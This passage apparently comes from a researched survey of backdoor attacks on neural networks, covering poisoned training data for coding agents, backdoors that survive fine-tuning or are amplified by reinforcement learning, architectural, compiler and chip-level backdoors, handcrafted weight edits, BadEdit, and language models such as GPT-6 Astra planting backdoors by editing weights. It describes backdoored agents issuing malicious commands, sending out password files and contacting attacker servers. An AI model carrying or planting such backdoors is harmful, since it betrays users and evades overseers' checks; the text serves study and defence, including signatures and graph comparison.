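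They compared two designs for the poison. Demonstrations were invented chats in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the malicious command. Declarations were ordinary-looking documents, such as manual pages, that stated that the trigger calls for the command. They also used two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of symbols, which the attacker must put somewhere the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which can come up in normal work.

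The table gives the share of test prompts on which the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts, after all the clean training:

| Trigger | Demonstrations | Declarations |
|---|---|---|
| Company name in a file path | 3.2% | 92.7% |
| Rare symbols | 0.0% | 10.5% |

The success rate for a single attempt can be much lower than the rate over 32 attempts. If every prompt has the same chance $p$ of success per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 32 is $1-(1-p)^{32}$. A result of 92.7 percent then corresponds to a $p$ of 7.9 percent, and 10.5 percent to a $p$ of 0.35 percent. If some prompts work better than others, the average chance per attempt is higher than these figures. An attacker may still need only one success, and an agent may meet the trigger many times.

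The strongest backdoor, which combined declarations with the file-path trigger, did not weaken with later training. Its success rate was low right after pretraining because the models had not yet learned the chat format, but it reached 92.0 percent after supervised fine-tuning and was 92.7 percent at the end of training. Hu and colleagues suggest that declarations teach the model a false fact that clean training never corrects, whereas clean conversations can overwrite the reply it learns from demonstrations.

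With declarations, the file-path trigger worked on 13.1 percent of prompts in the smallest model, 51.9 percent in the middle one and 92.7 percent in the largest. When the trigger was absent, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06 percent of attempts. But the poisoned 0.1 percent of the data was about 500,000 documents, far more than the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed to make models produce gibberish. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare-symbol trigger worked on only 1.4 percent of prompts.

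### Backdoors in models from other companies

Some developers begin with another company's finished model. For example, the coding company Cursor made Composer 2 by putting Kimi K2.5 through further pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues studied what happens if the supplied model has a backdoor. They planted a backdoor in each of three coding models, with about 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, to make them send out a file of passwords and keys.

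Clean supervised fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate from 100 percent to 8, 20 and 7 percent in the three models. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 7, 20 and 8 percent. With 100 test inputs per model, these one-point changes are too small to distinguish from chance. In a second test, the largest model's rate rose from 6 to 12 percent during reinforcement learning, but that could also be chance.

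The attacker can prepare for the fine-tuning. Zhan and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter model an extra round of training before release to strengthen the backdoor and align its gradient with clean training. The success rate was then 74 percent after fine-tuning and 76 percent after reinforcement learning. With the same preparation, the rates for the largest model were 37 and 36 percent.

A developer who tested the largest model against the original would have noticed a drop in accuracy, though. The model solved 33.7 percent of a set of programming tasks before the attack and only 6.7 percent after the backdoor was added.

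### When clean training helps the attacker

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a backdoor if the planted behaviour earns a reward. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, the behaviour was to send the user's question to the attacker's server, which returned the correct answer. After supervised fine-tuning on poisoned data, the models did this on at most 0.2 percent of inputs. Clean reinforcement learning then rewarded correct answers, including those the models got by contacting the server.

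With Qwen3-8B, the rate stayed at zero for the first 144 steps and was close to 100 percent by step 300. The rate reached about 20 percent on questions from other datasets. The same procedure failed when it started from a model trained on a smaller share of poison.

The attacker's server can also teach the model something new during reinforcement learning. When the server's replies included an advertisement for a brand of 3D printer, Qwen3-8B learned to copy it. The share of its answers to separate questions about printers that mentioned the brand rose from 7 to 68 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy the advertisement but still learned to contact the server.

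Other attacks are designed to begin working only after a customer fine-tunes the model. Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Dormant Backdoor*, simulated a customer's fine-tuning on public images and adjusted the model so that this training would activate the backdoor. On five image datasets, the attack success rate was below 1 percent before fine-tuning and above 99 percent afterwards, so a customer who left the model unchanged would have been safe from the backdoor. With BadNets, the rate was above 80 percent before the same fine-tuning and between 4 and 99 percent afterwards.

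Adding clean data to a poisoned training set can even make a backdoor appear. In an experiment in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), poisoned lists of numbers alone never taught a model to answer in German, but adding similar lists without the trigger produced the backdoor. The proposed explanation is that a model trained only on poisoned lists links the behaviour to the task, whereas a model that also sees clean lists can learn that the behaviour depends on the trigger.

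### How training starts again

The simplest way for a fixed model to return to training is a scheduled update, in which the developer collects new data and trains a new version, either from scratch or from the old weights. A customer may also fine-tune a copy, or pay the provider to do it through an interface. In both cases, new data can affect the model again.

In federated learning, many participants train copies of a model on their own devices, and an operator combines the changes. If participant $i$ proposes a change $\Delta_i$, a simple average over $n$ participants gives

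$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta_i$$

The operator never sees the data behind each $\Delta_i$, so a participant can train on poisoned examples without anyone inspecting them, and can try again in each new round.

Some models also train while they are in use. Test-time adaptation uses every user's input as training data to adjust the model's weights, for instance to help a camera system cope with fog. These inputs have no labels, so a common method makes the model more confident in its existing predictions. If the cat and dog classifier gives a foggy photograph a 60 percent chance of being a dog, the update raises that figure.

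*FedPoisonTTP* (2025) cites earlier experiments showing that a few malicious inputs can greatly reduce the accuracy of a model that adapts during use, and applies the idea to federated systems in which each participant's model adapts this way. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes a more selective attack, in which a clean model learns during use to misclassify only inputs that contain a trigger. The attacker needs no access to the original training or its data.

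### One model through two releases

The dates below are invented. They follow a language model whose developer releases a new version every six months.

| Date | Event | Can new poison enter? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | The developer collects web text for version 1 | Yes, from pages already online |
| January to April | Pretraining | Only if someone can alter the stored data |
| May | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes, through hired writers or websites that the model contacts |
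| 1 June | Version 1 goes into use with fixed weights | No |
| 10 July | An attacker publishes poisoned pages | No, version 1 stays the same |
| August | A customer fine-tunes a copy of version 1 | Yes, but only into that copy |
| 1 September | The developer collects web text for version 2 | Yes, including the July pages if filters miss them |
| September to November | Training of version 2 | Through the same routes as for version 1 |
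| 1 December | Version 2 replaces version 1 | No |

The July pages can't affect the developer's service until December, nearly five months after the attacker published them. They never affect copies of version 1 that customers keep unchanged.

A backdoor that entered version 1 in January could also reach version 2. If the developer starts from the old weights, version 2 inherits the backdoor, though the autumn training may weaken it. If its success rate fell from 100 to 20 percent, as in the 7-billion-parameter model that Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned, version 2 would still misbehave on one triggered input in five. Even if the developer trains from scratch, the poisoned pages may still be online and enter the new training set.

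### What an attacker can still change

Between training runs, a model's output $y$ depends on four things:

$$y = R_H(P, \theta, x)$$

The hardware $H$ runs the program $P$ with the weights $\theta$ on the input $x$. An attacker who can't influence training has to change at least one of these four. The attacker can add instructions to the program, edit the stored weights, disturb the hardware so that the weights in memory change while the model runs, or choose an input that produces the wrong answer.

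## Can a backdoor be added to the program around the weights?

An attacker can give a finished model a backdoor by adding operations to its program, without changing any of its weights. The attacker could be whoever distributes the file, writes the model's definition, provides the compiler or makes the chip.

### The graph in a model file

Weights are only lists of numbers. To run a model, a device also needs instructions for which operations to perform on them and in what order. Many model files store these instructions as a graph, where each node is an operation, such as a multiplication or an addition, and each link carries the result of one operation to the next.

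In an ordinary program, an attacker can plant a backdoor with an "if" statement that runs only when the trigger is present. The graph of a neural network usually has no such statement, because every operation runs on every input. In DeepPayload, Li and colleagues got the same effect with arithmetic. They added a second, much smaller network, the trigger detector, which receives the same photograph as the original model and estimates the probability that it contains the trigger. The added branch sets $m$ to 1 if that probability is above one half and to 0 otherwise. It then computes

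$$\text{output} = m \times \text{target} + (1-m) \times \text{original}$$

Suppose the cat and dog classifier gives a cat photograph the probabilities 0.93 for "cat" and 0.07 for "dog", and the attacker's target is 0.01 for "cat" and 0.99 for "dog". Without the trigger, $m$ is 0 and the program outputs the original probabilities. When the trigger is present, the original network still computes "cat", but $m$ is 1, so the branch multiplies that answer by zero and outputs the target instead.

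### What the detector needs and how well it works

DeepPayload avoids training the victim's model, but the attacker still has to train the detector. Li and colleagues took five photographs of each trigger and pasted them into about 13,000 public photographs at different sizes, angles and brightness levels. They also pasted in unrelated pictures so the detector would learn to ignore other objects. Training took about an hour on one consumer graphics card. It didn't require the victim's model or training data, so an attacker can train one detector and reuse it in many image models.

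To test the detectors, 30 people took photographs indoors and outdoors, and of faces. The triggers were a warning icon on a phone screen, a handwritten letter T and a face mask. The attack success rate was 89.3 percent for the icon, 73.2 percent for the mask and 58.1 percent for the letter. The 93.5 percent success rate in the paper's abstract is the detector's overall accuracy for the icon, which also counts photographs without it. The published percentages correspond to 75 detections in 84 photographs with the icon and 2 false alarms in 86 without it.

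Li and colleagues then added the icon detector to five standard image classifiers. It delayed each answer by 0.2 to 1.3 milliseconds, while the classifiers themselves took 29 to 192 milliseconds. Accuracy on 2,000 ImageNet photographs fell by 0.9 to 1.4 points.

### Why accuracy falls when no weight changes

The only way this branch can lower clean accuracy is by firing when there is no trigger. Let $\varphi$ be the false trigger rate, $A$ the original model's accuracy, and $T$ the share of clean inputs for which the attacker's forced answer happens to be correct. The original model answers a share $1-\varphi$ of the clean inputs, and the backdoor answers the rest. If the false triggers are spread evenly over the inputs, the attacked model's clean accuracy is $(1-\varphi)A + \varphi T$, so

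$$\text{clean accuracy loss} = A - \big[(1-\varphi)A + \varphi T\big] = \varphi\,(A - T)$$

With ten equally common classes, a forced answer is right 10 percent of the time. If the model is 90 percent accurate and the backdoor misfires on 1 percent of clean inputs, accuracy falls by 0.01 × (90 − 10) = 0.8 points. With two equally common classes, the forced answer is right half the time, so accuracy falls by 0.4 points.

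If the false triggers are not spread evenly, $A$ and $T$ have to be measured on the inputs that set off the backdoor. In the earlier cat and dog example, the backdoor fired on 20 of 1,000 clean images. The untouched model classified all 20 correctly, and "dog" was the right answer for 8 of them, or 40 percent. The loss was therefore 0.02 × (100 − 40) = 1.2 points.

The formula also gives a rough false trigger rate for DeepPayload. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, $T$ is about 0.1 percent, so the measured losses imply that the detector falsely triggered on 1.3 to 2.0 percent of photographs. That is close to the 2 false alarms in 86 photographs from the user test. The losses are 18 to 28 photographs out of 2,000, so the differences between the five classifiers could be due to chance.

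Poisoning can lower clean accuracy in other ways, because the backdoor and the ordinary task share weights. With an added branch, the model loses no clean accuracy if the attacker can build a detector that never fires on clean inputs.

### Replacing the model in a phone app

To see whether real products were vulnerable to this attack, Li and colleagues collected 43,507 Android apps and found 116 that contained a model in one of two common formats. They automatically added the backdoor to each model and repackaged the app, counting the attack as a success if the app ran without crashing. It succeeded on 54 apps. Twenty-one of these, including payment and banking apps, had more than 100,000 downloads. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, reported no problem with any of the 54 altered apps.

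Protections against repackaging caused 34 of the 62 failures, such as a check that stops an app from running if its signature doesn't match the developer's. The other 28 occurred because the attack couldn't read the model's format or handle its type of input. Li and colleagues expected that further engineering would solve most of these.

The figure of 54 counts the apps that accept a replacement model, without measuring how easily an attacker could get the model onto someone's phone. In the simplest case, the victim would have to install an altered copy of the app instead of the genuine one. An attacker who can intercept a model that the app downloads later, or overwrite one in shared storage, wouldn't need to repackage the app.

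### Added neurons and modules

Some attacks before DeepPayload also left the original weights unchanged. PoTrojan, the 2018 attack by Zou and colleagues, adds one or a few neurons. In their smallest example, a network converts four binary digits into a decimal number. The added neuron sums the four digits and fires only if the sum is 4, which happens only for the input 1111. It then subtracts 1 from the network's output, changing it from 14.922 to 13.922, which rounds to 14 instead of 15. The outputs for the other 15 inputs don't change.

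In a larger network, the added neuron sums the outputs of an earlier layer and activates only when the result exactly matches the sum produced by one chosen picture. Fine-tuning would probably disable such a backdoor, because it changes the earlier layer's outputs and therefore the sum.

TrojanNet, which Tang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed, adds a separate module of 32 neurons that looks at a small patch of the image. The attack combines the two networks' scores:

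$$y = \alpha\, y_{\text{module}} + (1-\alpha)\, y_{\text{original}} \qquad \alpha > 0.5$$

On a clean image, the module should output only zeros. All the original scores then shrink by the same factor, so the highest-scoring label stays the same. When the module detects its trigger with full confidence, the target label scores at least $\alpha$ and no other label can score more than $1-\alpha$. A final step rescales the scores so that they look like ordinary probabilities.

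Tang and colleagues reported a 100 percent attack success rate and no effect on the original task, even with a separate trigger for every label. They call the attack "training-free", but they did train the module. An unrelated attack with the same name hides a backdoor by secretly rearranging a network's weights, according to *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (2022).

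### Backdoors in the architecture

DeepPayload's detector and TrojanNet's module both have weights of their own, so their backdoors stop working if an owner keeps the altered graph but resets every weight and trains from scratch. A detector made only of fixed operations has no weights, so this reset would not remove it.

*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first backdoor of this kind. The attacker publishes a model's definition, the code that describes its layers, and the victim can then train it on different data. The definition includes an extra path from the input image directly to a late layer. Fixed operations on this path produce a large number wherever very bright and very dark pixels lie close together, as in a small checkerboard, and that number disrupts the network's later calculations.

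On CIFAR-10, the checkerboard reduced accuracy to 10.0 percent, no better than guessing among ten classes. Without it, the network's accuracy was 80.2 percent, compared with 81.4 percent for an ordinary network. Bober-Irizar and colleagues then reset the weights and trained the network to recognise celebrities. The BadNets backdoor and another made by editing weights disappeared, but the architectural one still reduced accuracy to chance. In the examples they show, the network labelled every face with the trigger as Will Smith.

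The attacker couldn't choose that label, because the design treats all outputs alike and the attacker doesn't know what the victim's weights will be. The detector also responded slightly to ordinary images. If that happens often during training, the network can learn to cancel the backdoor.

Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, removed these limits. They made logic gates from fixed arithmetic operations. One type of gate, NAND, outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1, and combinations of NAND gates can express any yes-or-no rule. The attacker can therefore build a detector for any chosen pattern. In one design, the altered network computes

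$$f^*(x) = f_\theta(x)\,\big(1 - d(x)\big)$$

where $f_\theta$ is the ordinary network, and the detector $d(x)$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. With the trigger, the output is zero whatever the weights $\theta$ are. The gradient used in training is

$$\nabla_\theta f^*(x) = \big(1 - d(x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)$$

which is also zero for triggered inputs. Even an owner who has found the trigger and trains on correctly labelled examples of it can't remove the backdoor, because those examples never change the weights. On clean inputs, both the output and the gradient are the same as in the ordinary network.

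Langford and colleagues tested 12 backdoor designs, some of which force a chosen label. All had a 100 percent attack success rate and no accuracy loss. When they trained the altered and ordinary networks with the same random seed, the weights were identical to the last bit. The median design needed nine extra lines of code and slowed the network by 5.4 percent, but one slowed it more than a hundredfold. With deliberately imprecise detectors, the accuracy loss reached 2.2 points.

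The proof that the backdoor survives assumes that the owner keeps the attacker's definition of the network. An owner who writes the network from an independent description doesn't inherit the backdoor.

### Would a reviewer notice?

In a user study, Langford and colleagues found that machine-learning developers identified the suspicious parts of a model's definition in only 37 percent of cases. Before the developers knew about the backdoors, they preferred the backdoored version in 33 percent of comparisons, often because of its coding style. Language models were better than people at finding the backdoors.

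Reviewers did even worse in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026), which tested 14 people on two models that process both images and text. Eight preferred the backdoored version of Qwen3-VL, and ten preferred the backdoored version of BLIP. After being warned that there might be a backdoor, one person found it in Qwen3-VL and no one found it in BLIP. Several flagged harmless code. The sample is small, but reviewers who find a backdoor once in 28 attempts offer little protection.

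It is unclear whether anyone has used such a backdoor in a real attack. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) describes a commercial scanner that examined 4.47 million versions of models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The scanner raised about 352,000 warnings of all kinds, some of them for graphs with branches that resemble architectural backdoors. The survey says that no public analysis had shown that these branches could be triggered, but elsewhere it calls similar findings confirmed. The first description is safer to rely on, because an unusual branch may have an innocent purpose.

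### Backdoors inserted by a compiler

Before a model runs on a phone or another device, a compiler often translates its graph into instructions for that hardware. In 1984, Ken Thompson showed that a compiler can add a backdoor to a program whose source code is clean. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) applied this idea to neural networks.

In this attack, a malicious compiler adds a trigger detector and a switch while it translates the model. The attacker could distribute such a compiler, contribute the malicious code to an existing one, or offer models that are already compiled. The training data, weights and original graph are all clean, so checking them doesn't reveal the backdoor. Retraining doesn't help, because the compiler adds the backdoor again to each new version. Compiling the original model with an uncompromised compiler produces a model without the backdoor.

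Clifford and colleagues reported a 100 percent attack success rate and no change on clean inputs. Their triggers are very unlikely to occur by accident. For text, the trigger is a particular pattern of gaps between repetitions of a common word such as "and". They estimate that there are nearly five million such patterns, and the one they chose never appeared in Wikipedia. Because the false trigger rate is near zero, the formula for accuracy loss also gives nearly zero.

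The backdoor is visible in principle in the compiled program. When Clifford and colleagues translated one language model's machine code back into a readable form, the backdoor had added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line function. They thought only someone who already knew the attack could practically find it.

Even a compiler that nobody has tampered with can activate a backdoor. Compilers rearrange arithmetic to make it faster, and computers round after each operation, so the order can affect the result. If a computer keeps three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each addition rounds back down, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. In the first models examined in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025), compiling changed the outputs by at most about one part in a million and didn't change any of the labels checked.

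They then built models that magnify this tiny difference when a trigger is present. Before compilation, the trigger had no effect and four backdoor detectors found nothing. After compilation, the attack success rate was 100 percent, and the labels on clean inputs still matched those of the original model. They tested six models with three unmodified compilers on two kinds of hardware. This attacker must supply specially prepared weights but needs no access to the compiler. Fine-tuning before compilation might upset the balance the attack depends on.

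Chen and colleagues also searched 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face for inputs on which a model's two highest scores were almost equal, so that a small rounding difference could change the label. They found what they call natural triggers in 31 of the models. Nobody planted these weaknesses, and they give an attacker less control than a backdoor that forces a chosen label on any input.

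### Splitting the backdoor between model and chip

In *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025), a manufacturer making a specialised chip for a customer's model puts part of a backdoor in the hardware. The manufacturer alters one to three of the model's neurons so that they give unusually high values when the trigger is present. A small circuit detects those values, and a second circuit then raises the score of the attacker's label. Both circuits are part of the chip's design, unlike the faults that an attacker can induce in an unaltered chip while it runs.

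Unlike DeepPayload, this attack changes a few weights, but the altered model still classifies triggered images correctly on a chip without the malicious circuits. The attack success rate was at most 0.6 percent on such a chip and between 93 and 100 percent on a chip with the circuits. Clean accuracy fell by up to 2.8 points, with the largest losses on ImageNet. In the circuit designs that Amgain and colleagues evaluated, the additions increased the chip's area by at most 0.1 percent and its power use by at most 3.4 percent.

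The attack success rate stayed between 89.5 and 100 percent after fine-tuning or pruning, which removes neurons that seem unnecessary. Fine-tuning on triggered images didn't help because the model already labeled them correctly, so there was no error to correct. Training from scratch would erase the altered neurons, but a manufacturer that receives the new weights could alter them again.

### Access and retraining

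| Attack | Who can carry it out | What they change | What happens if the owner retrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPayload | Someone who can replace the model file | The graph, with a trained detector | A newly trained and compiled file replaces it |
| PoTrojan | The model's designer or a distributor | The graph, with a few neurons | Fine-tuning probably breaks it |
| TrojanNet | The model's designer or a distributor | The graph, with a trained module | Resetting all the weights destroys it |
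| Architectural backdoor | The author of the model's definition | The graph, with fixed operations | The best designs survive any retraining |
| ImpNet | The supplier of the compiler or compiled model | The compiled program | The malicious compiler adds it again |
| Backdoor activated by an honest compiler | The supplier of the weights | The weights | Fine-tuning may break it |
| HAMLOCK | A chip manufacturer with access to the weights | A few neurons and the chip | It survives fine-tuning |

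### Checking the supplier's work

A digital signature lets a device check who issued a file, which works well against an outsider who replaces the model in a finished app. Like a hash, though, it can't reveal a backdoor that was in the file before it was signed, such as one the supplier's own compiler added. Clifford and colleagues therefore argue that a signature is useful only if the customer can trust the signer's whole supply chain.

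Comparing a model's graph with a trusted description of the model can reveal an addition that a signature would miss. DeepPayload's branch, for example, would appear as an extra path from input to output. Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest rejecting any architecture with such a path. They also suggest looking for parts whose output never changes on normal inputs, since these could be trigger detectors.

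The comparison is harder after compilation, because even compilers that haven't been tampered with change the graph. For example, a compiler may replace (0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1 with 0.1x + 0.2. According to Childress and colleagues, comparing graphs can also miss a backdoor whose parts are spread among many ordinary operations. If the attacker wrote the reference description, the backdoor will be in both graphs, so they will match.

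With reproducible builds, several independent parties compile the same source with the same tools and check that they get identical files. A mismatch can reveal that someone tampered with one copy. But if all the parties use the same malicious compiler, they all produce the same backdoored file. The check also passes when the backdoor is in the source, or when an unmodified compiler activates it.

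If the attacker supplied the graph, the owner can copy the weights into an independently written version of the network. This removes DeepPayload, TrojanNet and the exact architectural backdoors with little or no loss of accuracy, because the original weights never depended on the added branch. It doesn't remove a backdoor in the weights, and the owner still needs a trustworthy compiler and chip.

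None of these checks on files would find HAMLOCK's circuits. An owner could run the same inputs on a second chip from an unrelated manufacturer and investigate any disagreement, since the second chip would label triggered images correctly. Running every input twice roughly doubles the computation, which may be too much for the small, low-power devices that HAMLOCK targets.

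## Can stored weights be edited without training?

An attacker who can overwrite a model's file can plant a backdoor by changing some of its stored weights. One published method needs no data and takes less than a second. Changing the weights leaves the model's computation graph the same, so comparing the graph with the original, which would expose DeepPayload, doesn't reveal the change.

### A neuron that stays at zero

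Many networks use neurons that add up their weighted inputs and output the sum if it is positive, and zero otherwise:

$$s(x) = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_n w_n x_n + b\Big)$$

Suppose an attacker takes one such neuron in the first layer of the cat and dog classifier and sets its weights to zero for all but three pixels. Brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the trigger makes those pixels white, black and white. With weights of 1, −1 and 1 and $b = -1.9$, the trigger gives 2 − 1.9, so the neuron outputs 0.1. An ordinary photograph with brightness values of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8 at those pixels gives 1.6 − 1.9 = −0.3, so the neuron outputs zero. If later weights multiply the output by 100, the trigger adds 10 to the score for "dog", while the ordinary photograph adds nothing.

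For a trigger of this kind, where every pixel takes the extreme value that its weight favours, the neuron's output is

$$s(x) = \max\Big(0,\ \lambda - \sum_n |w_n|\,|x_n - \delta_n|\Big)$$

where $\delta_n$ is the trigger's value at pixel $n$ and $\lambda$ is the output when the trigger is present, here 0.1. The neuron therefore fires only if the three pixels differ from the trigger by less than 0.1 in total. If pixels were random and independent, that would happen in one photograph in 6,000. With nine pixels, it would happen less than once in 100 trillion.

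Pixels in real images aren't independent, and plain white or black patches are common. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Hong, Carlini and Kurakin used a blue square instead of a white one as the trigger for photographs of house numbers, because some of the photographs already had a white lower right corner.

The edit can lower clean accuracy even if the neuron never triggers falsely, because the edited model then treats clean inputs as the original would with that neuron removed. Any false triggers, which also reduce accuracy when a branch is added instead, lower accuracy further.

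Clean fine-tuning may not remove this backdoor. As long as the neuron outputs zero on clean photographs, its gradient is also zero, so training on them doesn't change its weights. Clean training could still strengthen the evidence for "cat", as in the earlier toy classifier, but that evidence would have to outweigh a push of 10. Training that also shrinks all weights slightly at each step could weaken the neuron.

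### Handcrafted backdoors

Gu and colleagues multiplied some weights by hand to strengthen a backdoor that came from poisoned data. Hong and colleagues later showed that an attacker could create the whole backdoor by hand. They first showed that a single neuron can act as a logical "and", "or" or "not". An attacker can in principle combine such neurons to write any trigger condition into the weights, as with the gates in architectural backdoors.

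Most weights in a trained network already affect its output. Hong and colleagues therefore looked for neurons whose removal would not reduce accuracy, and altered them to respond to the trigger. They needed 50 to 250 images similar to the training data, which an attacker could collect from public sources. The process took a few minutes for small networks and about an hour for a large face-recognition network.

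Backdoors handcrafted by editing weights had an attack success rate of at least 96 percent on four image datasets and lowered clean accuracy by at most about 3 points. Poisoning preserved accuracy better on handwritten digits, where poisoned networks kept their original 97 percent and handcrafted ones scored 94 or 95 percent. On house numbers, however, poisoning lowered one small network's accuracy from 81 to 74 percent, while handcrafting left it at 81 percent.

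For the CIFAR-10 and face-recognition networks, Hong and colleagues also adjusted the trigger's pattern to suit the network. This makes the edit easier but limits the attacker's choice of trigger, which is one of the four criteria for judging a backdoor.

They then fine-tuned the attacked networks on clean images for five epochs, which lowered the success rate by up to 11 points for handcrafted backdoors and up to 16 for poisoned ones. To make the handcrafted backdoors resist fine-tuning, they had set the altered neurons to stay near zero on clean inputs, as in the toy example.

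### Editing without data

*Data Free Backdoor Attacks* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that doesn't need sample images. It uses one neuron in each layer except the last. The first neuron works like the toy neuron, and the others amplify its output and pass it on. The attacker chooses where the trigger goes, but the first neuron's existing weights determine the trigger's pattern.

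The attack by Cao and colleagues took less than a second without a graphics processor and succeeded 100 percent of the time in all ten combinations of dataset and network. Accuracy fell by less than 1 percentage point on the four smaller datasets. On ImageNet, it fell from 76.1 to 73.5 percent for one network and from 77.4 to 74.7 percent for another. Almost no clean test images activated the backdoor, so these losses came mainly from the loss of the neurons' original functions. The researchers chose the neurons largely at random, which they suspect does more harm on a complex task.

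They also compared their attack with handcrafting on handwritten digits. Accuracy was 95.5 percent with their method and 95.3 percent with handcrafting, a difference small enough to be chance. Their attack succeeded 100 percent of the time and handcrafting 94.6 percent, though Hong and colleagues had reported 100 percent for handcrafting on the same dataset.

Cao and colleagues proved that fine-tuning on data that never activates the chosen neurons leaves those neurons' weights unchanged. They also proved that a detector can't distinguish the backdoored network from a clean one if it looks only at outputs or gradients on inputs that don't activate the backdoor. This doesn't rule out a detector that reads the weights, where a neuron connected to only a small patch of the image might stand out.

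### A backdoor as an edited fact

A trigger word can appear anywhere in a text, so a backdoor in a language model cannot rely on the trigger being in a fixed position. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) adapted a technique that other researchers had developed to correct facts in language models.

The technique treats certain layers as a memory. The model represents a phrase such as "the capital of France" as a list of numbers, the key $k$. The layer multiplies the key by its weights $W$ to give a value, $v = Wk$, which makes "Paris" a likely continuation. To change the fact, an editor looks for a small change $\Delta$ to the weights that gives this key a new value. In BadEdit, the key represents the trigger, and the new value makes the attacker's answer likely:

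$$\min_{\Delta}\ \lVert (W+\Delta)K - V\rVert + \lVert (W+\Delta)K_b - V_b\rVert$$

The first term keeps the existing keys $K$ matched to their values $V$, and the second matches the trigger's keys $K_b$ to the attacker's values $V_b$. In the simplest case, with a single trigger key $k$, the smallest edit also changes the value for an ordinary phrase's key $k'$, by a fraction $(k \cdot k')/(k \cdot k)$ of the change for the trigger. If the two keys have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.02, the ordinary phrase's value changes by 2 percent as much as the trigger's. Rare trigger words reduce this side effect because few ordinary phrases have similar keys.

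The model represents the trigger differently in different sentences, so one key is not enough. BadEdit therefore uses 15 example texts, each with and without the trigger. Fitting weights to these examples resembles a very small training run, but without repeated gradient steps on the model's weights.

The researchers tested GPT-2-XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion. The edit took 120 seconds and 10 gigabytes of graphics memory on GPT-2-XL, and 380 seconds and 32 gigabytes on GPT-J. Poisoned fine-tuning on 67,349 examples took 2.2 hours and 60 gigabytes on GPT-2-XL, and 4.5 hours and 70 gigabytes on GPT-J. Both methods had success rates above 99 percent on film reviews and news articles.

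BadEdit barely affected ordinary performance. With a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J's accuracy on film reviews fell from 92.66 to 92.55 percent. On an unrelated question-answering test, GPT-2-XL gave exactly the right answer 44.5 percent of the time before the edit and 44.3 percent after. Poisoned fine-tuning lowered that figure to 31.6 percent.

That comparison may make poisoning look worse than it is. The fine-tuning examples all came from a single task, and half were poisoned. Narrow fine-tuning can damage a model's other abilities even when the data is clean, as it did with Llama, and Li, Li and colleagues did not test a cleanly fine-tuned model for comparison.

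The backdoors added by editing also still worked after fine-tuning on the full clean dataset for each task. Their success rate stayed above 99 percent in GPT-2-XL, but in GPT-J it fell to 89 percent on film reviews and 85 percent on news.

### Language models as editors

The attacks above depend on editing methods that specialists designed. In November 2026, MIT researchers reported that general-purpose language models could edit other networks themselves. Their paper, *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, describes this ability, called weight-space programming, as reading and writing weights directly from a plain-language description, without gradient descent.

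In one of the original experiments, editing 0.016 percent of a small model's weights raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9 to 48.1 percent. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gain to stopping the model from getting stuck in loops, not to better mathematics.

Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, tested whether language models could plant backdoors by editing a trained network's weights. They gave five models the weights and a description of the behaviour they wanted. The models had no examples from the task and could not run the network or compute its gradients. The researchers tested the edited networks afterwards and did not share the results with the models.

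The three target networks were a small digit classifier, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, which sorted news articles into four subjects. For Qwen, the researchers used one version with ordinary fine-tuning and another with LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning. The table compares edits by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with poisoned fine-tuning of the same starting models:

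| Target | Accuracy before | Accuracy after poisoning | Accuracy after editing | Attack success, poisoning | Attack success, editing | Weights edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | 94.99% | 95.19% | 94.99% | 99.82% | 100% | 6 weights |
| ResNet-18 | 91.96% | 90.67% | 90.53% | 94.58% | 100% | 0.75% |
| Qwen, ordinary fine-tuning | 94.79% | 94.02% | 94.50% | 100% | 100% | 0.02% |
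| Qwen, LoRA | 95.35% | 94.86% | 95.16% | 100% | 100% | 0.11% |

Editing lowered the first Qwen model's accuracy by 0.29 points, and poisoning lowered it by 0.77. The 0.48-point difference, measured on 7,600 articles, could be due to chance. On ResNet-18, editing lowered accuracy by 1.43 points and poisoning by 1.29. Both losses are too large to be due to chance, but the difference between them could be. Editing therefore didn't avoid the accuracy loss on ResNet-18, although the edited backdoor worked more often than the poisoned one.

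Editing and poisoning also produced similar rates of false triggers on ResNet-18. Before the attack, the network labelled 1.11 percent of clean images from other classes as the attacker's class. The share rose to 1.76 percent with editing and 1.82 percent with poisoning.

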